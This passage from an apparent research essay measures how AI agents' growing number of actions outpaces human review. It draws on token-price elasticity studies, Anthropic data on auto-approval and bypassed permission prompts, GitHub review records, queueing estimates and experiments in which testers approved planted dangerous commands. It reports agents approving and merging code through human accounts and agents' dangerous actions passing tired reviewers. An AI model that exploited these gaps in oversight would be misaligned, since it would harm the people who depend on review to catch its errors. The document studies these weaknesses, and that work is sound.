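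This result depends on Lisk's assumption that the whole market is twice the use observed on OpenRouter. When Lisk assumed 1.5 times that use, the elasticity rose to 1.10. The elasticity, like the main figure from Demirer and colleagues, includes the effect of customers switching from one product to another. Lisk's coefficients imply that if all prices fell by 1 percent, total use on OpenRouter would rise by only about 0.1 percent. But Lisk's model fixes the size of the whole market each week, so it cannot show cheaper tokens creating new demand.

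OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a sale that came closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenAI discounted two of its new models, Luna and Terra, and left a third, Sol, at list price. For most of that time, Luna cost 90 percent less than at launch and Terra 60 percent less. Compared with the weeks before the sale, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra, and 11 percent for Sol. If use of Luna and Terra would have grown at the same rate as use of Sol without the discounts, the elasticity was about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

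Both figures are well above what they would be for the whole market. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points. About three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so they cannot show how much of the extra use was new. A customer who moves an agent from a rival model to Luna creates no additional actions to review.

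| Source | What is compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Models of different quality | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | All open-source models, without allowing for their quality | 0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Companies selling the same open-source model | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of models by company and tier | 0.78 to 1.10 |
| OpenRouter's data on Luna | Use before and during a 90% discount | about 1.1 |
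| OpenRouter's data on Terra | Use before and during a 60% discount | about 1.8 |

A market-wide short-run elasticity below 1 fits these results best, because all the higher figures include switching. There is no reason in these studies to expect zero. An elasticity of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for the coverage calculation, although no study has established it, and it may be higher over several years.

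Tokens are also an imperfect measure of actions. *The Headless Firm* points out that cheaper tokens encourage longer reasoning, so part of the extra use goes to reasoning rather than more actions. If token use rises fivefold while each action takes twice as many tokens, the number of actions rises only 2.5-fold. A move from chatbots to agents has the opposite effect. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, and some of those tokens go to actions that a chatbot would not have taken.

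Subscribers respond differently to lower prices than OpenRouter's customers, who pay by the token. When OpenAI lowered its prices in July, it also changed how use of the cheaper models counts against paid subscriptions to Codex and ChatGPT Work. Subscribers who had been reaching their limits could then run more actions for the same monthly fee. Those who had never reached their limits already paid nothing for an extra action, so the change did not lower their cost.

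### Why price is hard to separate from other causes

The elasticity can't be calculated directly from the growth of AI, because price is not the only cause of that growth. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on computing power for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent. At those rates, a unit of capacity became about a fifth cheaper each year while its use tripled. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be almost 5. *Jevons or Bust*, by the investment firm a16z, describes a period in which the price per token fell to about a third and use grew fivefold, which would give an elasticity of about 1.5. During the six months that Lisk studied, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled while the prices of individual models barely changed, so the same calculation would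 give a very large elasticity.

These results differ so widely because they all attribute the growth in K to price. The investment firm's article concedes that its picture is incomplete and that looking at a chart doesn't establish a correlation. Other commentators are less careful. Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 despite much cheaper tokens, and quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who called this "Jevons paradox in action". The article based that claim on Silicon Data's index, which tracks prices. A rise in the index means that buyers were paying more per token, often for better models, and doesn't show what happened to total spending.

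Better models blur the distinction between price and K even in theory. Suppose a new model costs the same per action as its predecessor but succeeds twice as often. The price per action is unchanged, so the extra demand belongs to K. But the price per successful repair has halved, and by that measure the same demand is a response to price. For a task that no earlier model could do, there is no earlier price to compare with. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because customers kept moving to more capable models. By that measure, nearly all growth in use came from K, although the price of any given capability was falling fast.

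New models also arrive with new prices. Luna, Terra and Sol became available on July 9, less than three weeks before the discounts began, so OpenRouter compared the discount period with a period when customers were only starting to try them. When OpenRouter's discount ended on August 15, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled, with OpenAI's cuts to its own list prices still in force. Over the next six days, average daily use of the two models was 38 percent higher than during the discount. Presumably, customers had built the models into their products by then, and their demand was growing faster than the higher price reduced it.

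Demirer and colleagues tried to separate the effects of lower prices and better models by looking at what happened to use when new models launched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a top model in February 2025, replaced its predecessor almost token for token. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to total use without displacing other models. These cases suggest that cheap models create more new demand than better ones do. But they are only two launches in a fast-growing market, and other events in the same weeks could have affected the totals. After most major launches, total use continued along its existing trend.

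Demand can also influence price. A provider short of computing power can charge more when its model is popular, so high use coincides with high prices, which hides how much higher prices reduce use. To measure the elasticity properly, a provider would have to offer discounts to randomly chosen customers for long enough for them to change their products, and then count their actions as well as their tokens.

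The distinction affects what a firm can control when it plans its reviews. It can offset a fall in price by charging its own departments more for each action, but this does little about demand that grows because the models have become more useful. If the tripling of use in Lisk's data had occurred inside a single firm, with three times as many actions and 5 percent more review capacity, the share of actions it reviews would have dropped from 100 to 34 percent in half a year, even if prices had not fallen. Growth across a whole market is less alarming because part of it comes from new customers, who bring their own reviewers.

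## How many actions agents take and how many are reviewed

New customers may bring their own reviewers, but those reviewers don't necessarily check the agents' actions. Some of the broadest evidence comes from Anthropic, which receives requests from thousands of customers. For a February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own products. A Claude model estimated how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

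### Human involvement in a million tool calls

About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agents in the earlier example, which take 24,000 actions a day, would take 192 irreversible ones. The firm's ten reviewers could check all of these and still have time for more than 2,000 others, if someone could identify the 192 beforehand. Reversible actions can also do lasting damage. If an agent sets a wrong price in an online shop, the owner can correct it but may have to honor orders placed before the correction.

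People were less involved in complex work. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87 percent of calls showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps to approve. Anthropic also suspects that they come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom, but its API data don't show how experienced a user is.

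When Anthropic's staff checked the estimates by hand, the model was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It labeled 73 percent of the calls overall as having human involvement, so at least about 27 percent had no visible involvement. A customer's staff may still have checked the results later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the calls had no real consequences, since several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests.

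In Claude Code, where Anthropic could see whole sessions, users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, in which no action waits for permission, about 20 percent of the time. Users with 750 sessions chose it over 40 percent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

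Interruptions in 9 percent of turns suggest that auto-approval isn't the same as neglect, but they don't show that people were watching during the other 91 percent. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. In 32 percent of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. A person can feasibly watch a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but watching the longest turns is much less feasible. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

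The agent can also stop for human input. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 11 percent of these stops, it requested approval or confirmation before acting. A person then reviews that action, but the model selects which actions the person sees, so this won't catch mistakes the model doesn't detect.

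### From approval prompts to automated review

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but by summer many users had found ways around the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 percent of interactive sessions in June started with permission checks bypassed. About 62 percent of users had at some point used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code.

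The 25 percent describes how sessions started, across all users, while the 20 and 40 percent in the February study describe full auto-approval at different levels of experience, so the figures cannot be compared directly. Some developers who bypass the prompts run the agent in a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, so a bypass is not always reckless. Users who kept the prompts approved 97 percent of them, but that figure alone doesn't show how carefully users read the prompts.

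On August 14, Anthropic began using software to review agents' actions by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers initially had to turn this automated review on themselves. In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans would get the same default. The software blocks tool calls it classifies as too dangerous, and approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions contained at least one block, and in the rest the automated check gave no one a reason to look at an action.

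With this change, the share of actions that a person approves in advance falls close to zero in most sessions. The share of harmful actions stopped may still rise, because Anthropic found that the software blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The company has a commercial interest in this result, since agents that don't wait for people can do more work and use more tokens. It reports that developers at business customers who use the new mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Those who chose the mode may already have been more productive, and each additional pull request needs a reviewer.

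### Six agent hours for every employee hour

When a company uses agents for nearly everything, as Anthropic does, employees can have less attention to give each hour of agent work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organization. Agents had first passed employees in total hours in March.

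These ratios depend on how hours are counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* adds up the time of all subagents, so five subagents running for an hour count as five hours. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week, so six to one means about 240 agent hours per employee per week. If shorter waits count as agent time, some of those hours were idle. But the six-to-one ratio includes only agents that employees ran directly, not those that worked on their own.

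Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person. That leaves about 12 minutes of work in a one-hour session. If people had always answered at once, agents could have taken up to five times as many actions in the same time, even with no change in prices or models.

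But not all of this waiting was for review. Agents were waiting for instructions and next steps as well as for someone to confirm a result, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study. Hochstein (2026), an engineer, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, because providers charge for tokens, not waiting. Poorly prioritized requests are a more serious problem. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency, so a person cannot tell which request to look at first.

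Employees responded by spending more of their sessions on managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 percent in fall 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, an estimate based on 2,000 one-line chat summaries classified by a model. Meta-work includes writing standing instructions, planning work for other agents, setting one agent to check another and building dashboards to monitor them. Most of it is not review, because tasks like building a dashboard don't involve examining a particular action, though a dashboard may make later reviews quicker. The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

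### How much of the output a person could read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents wrote in a week. They converted tokens to words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words per minute. Dividing a 40-hour week by this time gives an upper limit on the share of the text that an employee could read.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Most that a person could read in 40 hours |
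|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week could cover about 9 percent of what the agents write, because reading all of it would take 424 hours. An engineer who reads for ten hours a week could cover about 2 percent. If the agents write twice as much, both percentages halve. Lawyers could still read everything, but it would take 65 percent of their week.

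The estimate assumes a reading speed suited to ordinary prose, but understanding code or logs takes longer. It also leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them. But much of what an agent writes, such as failed attempts it later corrected, doesn't need to be read. A reviewer who looks only at the commands an agent ran could cover a larger share of its actions than of its text.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the number of actions. At 0.75 words per token, 424 hours of reading corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens. If each action takes 200 tokens of output, as in the earlier example, the agents take about 42,000 actions per engineer per week. A person who spent two minutes on each action could review 1,200 in 40 hours, or just under 3 percent. The number of actions would be lower if the agents wrote more text for each one.

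Paying people to read what agents write costs far more than generating it. I use Gemini 4 Carbon's price of $20 per million output tokens as a stand-in for what Anthropic's engineers would pay for a frontier model. At that price, 8.5 million tokens cost about $170. Paying someone $60 an hour to read them for 424 hours would cost $25,440, or 150 times as much. The model also has to process the conversation before each action. In the earlier example, this raised the total to seven times the cost of the output. At that ratio, the agents' weekly bill would be nearly $1,200, and reading everything would still cost about 21 times as much as producing it. The reading would also take more than ten full-time readers for each engineer.

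Anthropic's engineers evidently don't read all the code Claude writes. Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the code for the team that develops Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, presumably by software.

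So far, the company has found no sign that agents write worse code than people. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had added to the same directory in the same month. Engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds at similar rates within 90 days. This comparison rules out many other explanations, but engineers may have given agents the easier changes. Engineers also have to notice a fault before they revert it, and they are less likely to notice one in code that few people have read.

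Even if the rate of faulty changes stayed the same, engineers would have about five times as many to find and undo, because each made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. The comparison also doesn't cover what agents do outside the code, such as sending messages. Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the company has not published the underlying data.

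### Activity across the market

Agents have spread well beyond the companies that make them. Anthropic reports in its economic research that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures don't show how many actions the agents took.

Most figures for total volume are in tokens. The data behind The Grid's price index covered 28.1 trillion tokens on one day in October 2026. If agents had used all of them on steps like the one priced earlier, at about 100,000 tokens each, they would have taken about 280 million actions. Reviewing each action for two minutes would have required almost 1.2 million people working eight hours that day.

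This is only an illustration of scale. Some of those tokens went to chats without any actions, while an agent at the start of a task may use far fewer than 100,000 tokens per step. The 761 million model calls in the sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 are closer to a count of actions. But a model call may request several actions or none, and the sample doesn't show how many actions people reviewed.

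### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Outsiders can inspect review records for GitHub's public projects, but these records track pull requests, which contain about 90 actions each on average. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks that show a project's popularity. Of these pull requests, 61 percent had no recorded review. Most of the reviewed ones were reviewed only by another AI system. The paper's counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 16 percent of all the pull requests examined.

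The picture changes in projects for which Duma and colleagues had pull requests by both agents and people:

| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| With a person taking part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of agents' work as of human work. The low overall figure therefore reflects the kind of project as well as the kind of author. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work in these projects were commands to an AI system, such as to fix something, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human work. The remaining comments included brief notes such as "thanks", so taking part doesn't always mean examining the code. Some careful reviews may also go uncounted, because a developer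 can read a change without leaving any record on GitHub.

The share without review has also fallen over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests, meaning those that projects accepted into their code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had dropped toward the steady level of about 14 percent for human-written ones. This is the best evidence that review can catch up after a new kind of agent arrives, at least in public projects and when measured in pull requests.

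But the reviewer was often the person who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that this person was the only reviewer for 40 percent of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5 percent of human-written ones had no reviewer other than their author. Agents' work therefore receives more independent review than human work if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The developer's check is still a review, but it is a weaker safeguard than a colleague's because the developer may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent.

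Projects can be stricter with agents than with their own staff. Five projects studied in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) merged only 12 percent of agents' pull requests that had no outside approval, compared with 61 percent of people's. Nearly all of these agent-written pull requests came from one agent, Devin. Most of the human-written ones that were merged were merged by the person who wrote them. At the software company Airbyte, for example, people merged 136 of the 145 pull requests they had written that nobody else had approved. In the project crewAI, a deletion went through when submitted under a person's name, but the same deletion stalled for lack of approval when submitted from a bot account.

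Agents' changes can also go unmerged when no person reviews them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) used agents' pull requests to test an industry claim that 80 percent of pull requests receive no human comment once AI review is on. Projects merged 45 percent of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. Developers also abandoned the AI-reviewed ones more often. However, people may have chosen to review the more promising changes.

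*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of 364 manually inspected merged pull requests from agents had no visible exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer. Feedback or corrections appeared in 29 of the 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but in 1 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Where there were none, a reviewer may have approved a good change at once, or a developer may have corrected the agent before it opened the pull request, when GitHub would not have recorded it.

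Private firms may be more likely to keep human approval and let work wait. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard followed 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about their paper, reports that firms wrote about 30 percent more code after adopting agents but did not complete significantly more tasks. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. In one case, the only engineer allowed to approve changes could look at a junior colleague's work about once a week. The extra requests could be due to poorer first drafts or to stricter approval rules that some firms introduced after outages.

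*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If every round takes equally long, the same reviewers can handle about 11 percent fewer AI-generated pull requests than human-written ones in the same time.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, which points to a wider change in how people review code rather than an effect of agents alone.

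An approval recorded under a person's name may have been issued by an AI agent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agent sessions opened nearly all of the lead developer's pull requests. The session transcripts also contained commands to approve and merge changes. A manual check of 15 apparent approvals and 15 apparent merges confirmed all of the approvals and 14 of the merges. Because the agents worked through human accounts, these actions could look like human decisions in GitHub's records. The transcripts show that an agent issued each command, but not who decided on it. The developer may have read a change and told the agent to approve it, or may never have looked at it.

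## How much a human reviewer can check, and how well

Even when a person gave the approval, its value as a check depends on whether they had time to review the action and noticed any problems. Time is easier to calculate, because it depends mainly on how many actions arrive and how long each review takes.

### Waiting for a reviewer

A reviewer who takes an average of two minutes to check an action can review 30 an hour. Even if agents send only 29 an hour, a queue will sometimes form, because actions arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. The reviewer can't prevent this by working ahead during idle periods, because the next actions haven't arrived yet.

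The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, arrivals at random moments and review times that vary at random around their average. The average time an action spends in the system, including both the wait and the review, is then

T = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer is busy | Average time per action | Actions in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% of the time | 4 minutes | 1 |
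| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| 31 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If a reviewer can check about 30 actions an hour, an increase from 24 to 29 arrivals an hour makes the average time from an action's arrival to the end of its review six times as long. At 31 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by about one action an hour in the long run.

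The formula for review capacity, R, assumes that reviewers are busy every minute. A firm that wants an answer within ten minutes on average can send this reviewer only 24 actions an hour, or 80 percent of R. If ten such reviewers share a single queue with 290 arrivals an hour, the average time is about seven minutes, instead of an hour with separate queues, because an action waits only when all ten are busy. But the ten reviewers cannot clear more than 300 actions an hour under any arrangement. Anthropic's engineers, whose agents write 424 hours' worth of reading a week, are far past the equivalent limit.

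Real queues differ from the model in two ways. An agent waiting for approval sends no further actions, so part of the delay shows up as idle agents rather than a longer queue. Reviewers also tend to hurry when work piles up, which shortens the queue but can lower the catch rate.

### The backlog of AI-found software flaws

Computer security has a well-documented backlog that people cannot clear. It consists of reports of software flaws rather than agent actions, but a person has to check each one. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving partner organizations access to a model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck was how quickly people could check, report and fix what the model found. Some of the people who maintain open-source projects asked the company to send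 reports more slowly.

Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. On November 2 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported. Another count puts the fixes at 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that the 217 are the flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.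 The larger number is the better measure of progress, but it is only 12 percent of the flaws reported.

Many of those reports are recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Neither fact explains the backlog in checking. Poireault reports that on October 8 Anthropic had more than 29,000 findings and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By November 2 it had nearly 9,000 more findings but had reviewed only a few hundred more. New findings were arriving roughly ten to twenty times as fast as people checked them.

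Findings can also lose value while they wait. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 2 duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and argues that other people find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect the timing of those updates.

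Sending unchecked findings straight to maintainers shifts the work of checking to them without reducing it. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. Since late October, they have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what they called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

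### Code review under load

Reviewers in firms can keep the queue short by looking less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

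Even at 68 percent coverage, the growth in volume meant that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If comments are a fair sign of careful reading, each person could do only a fairly fixed amount of it.

Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. AI review may have made up for the missing human review, or the human review may have been catching little. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, so it mainly rules out a sudden collapse in quality.

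*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects. It tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of a person's reviews, the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

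Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving under a growing workload. They concede that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Better code would not by itself explain why people took three times as long to get to it.

By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month they studied. The two findings are compatible because agents' pull requests skipped human review more often, which removes the wait for a reviewer.

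### What 1,053 testers let through

The ten reviewers in the earlier example stopped 80 percent of the harmful actions they saw. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that people answering approval prompts stop a far smaller share. The company used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

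The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The published counts also show how far the two checks overlapped:

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the software alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the software blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands that needed a second check.

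Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. In the example with 24 harmful actions a day, even reviewers who looked at every action would stop only about four at the early rate and about one at the later rate, instead of 19.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two percentage points either way. The setting matters more. The code wasn't the testers' own, and nothing they cared about could be deleted. A developer who knows which folder holds the only copy of a database may react differently to a command that deletes it. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they had not spent months clicking through the same prompts. If testers who approved everything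 quickly got through more prompts, they would account for more of the later responses, which could explain part of the decline during a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

Anthropic designed the test and sells the software that did better in it. Willison, who is often critical of agent security, nevertheless found it entirely believable that the software does better than people who have to give approval every few steps, but pointed out that it still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

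Anthropic examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and used a model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All the sessions had been flagged, so neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

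Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts in everyday use, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because if one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 percent. The comparison with plans is more telling, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve, although they may reject a plan because they want something else and not because it is dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

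### Older research on attention and automation

Psychologists knew long before AI agents that people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed submarines, had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in small steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each half hour after that. This decline applies most directly to someone who watches an agent run. An approval prompt does require a response, but the person can approve an action without reading the request.

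People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they must give an answer for every item. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did, because they had learned that the answer was nearly always no and stopped searching sooner. For the same reason, if an agent improves so that one in a thousand of its actions is harmful instead of one in ten, far fewer harmful actions occur, but the reviewer probably catches a smaller share of them.

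Over-trust in automation, or automation bias, has a different cause. People substitute the machine's judgment for their own. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event that the instruments plainly showed, students who had the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, about two thirds of the students followed it, although the instruments contradicted it. A fluent explanation from an agent may similarly lead a reviewer to trust it instead of checking the command itself.

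The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on work with industrial plants, that automation gradually erodes the skills operators need in an emergency. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong, but operators keep their skill by doing the routine work. Bainbridge also noted that designers install the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

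Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss by comparing colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI aid. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the drop.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies this research to agents. It describes approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person reviewing the agent's actions usually also wants the task finished, which gives them a reason to say yes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward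 agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these summaries will make later reviews even weaker. Their argument is a plausible extension of work on other technologies, but they don't measure how quickly the people who oversee agents lose their skill.

Companies that sell agents have reached a similar view of approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security has said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start doing a poor job "pretty quickly." Hembree (2026) replies in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon would profit if its customers stopped checking every action. That is a reason to want independent measurements, though the older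 experiments, which nobody ran to sell agents, support the same view.

### Whether training, better displays and fewer prompts help

Training seems to prevent only some of these failures, though it is usually the first remedy proposed. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested it in 2000 by teaching people about automation bias before a simulated flight. The trained participants followed wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many events that the computer failed to report. Working in pairs did not help either. Warning reviewers about automation bias is therefore unlikely, on its own, to make them notice a dangerous command that nothing has flagged.

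Practice seems to work better than warnings. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Firms could give reviewers similar practice with harmless imitations of dangerous commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend planted errors, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. All of these leave reviewers less time for real actions. If a tenth of the prompts are planted and a tenth of the day goes to breaks, reviewers check about a fifth fewer real actions.

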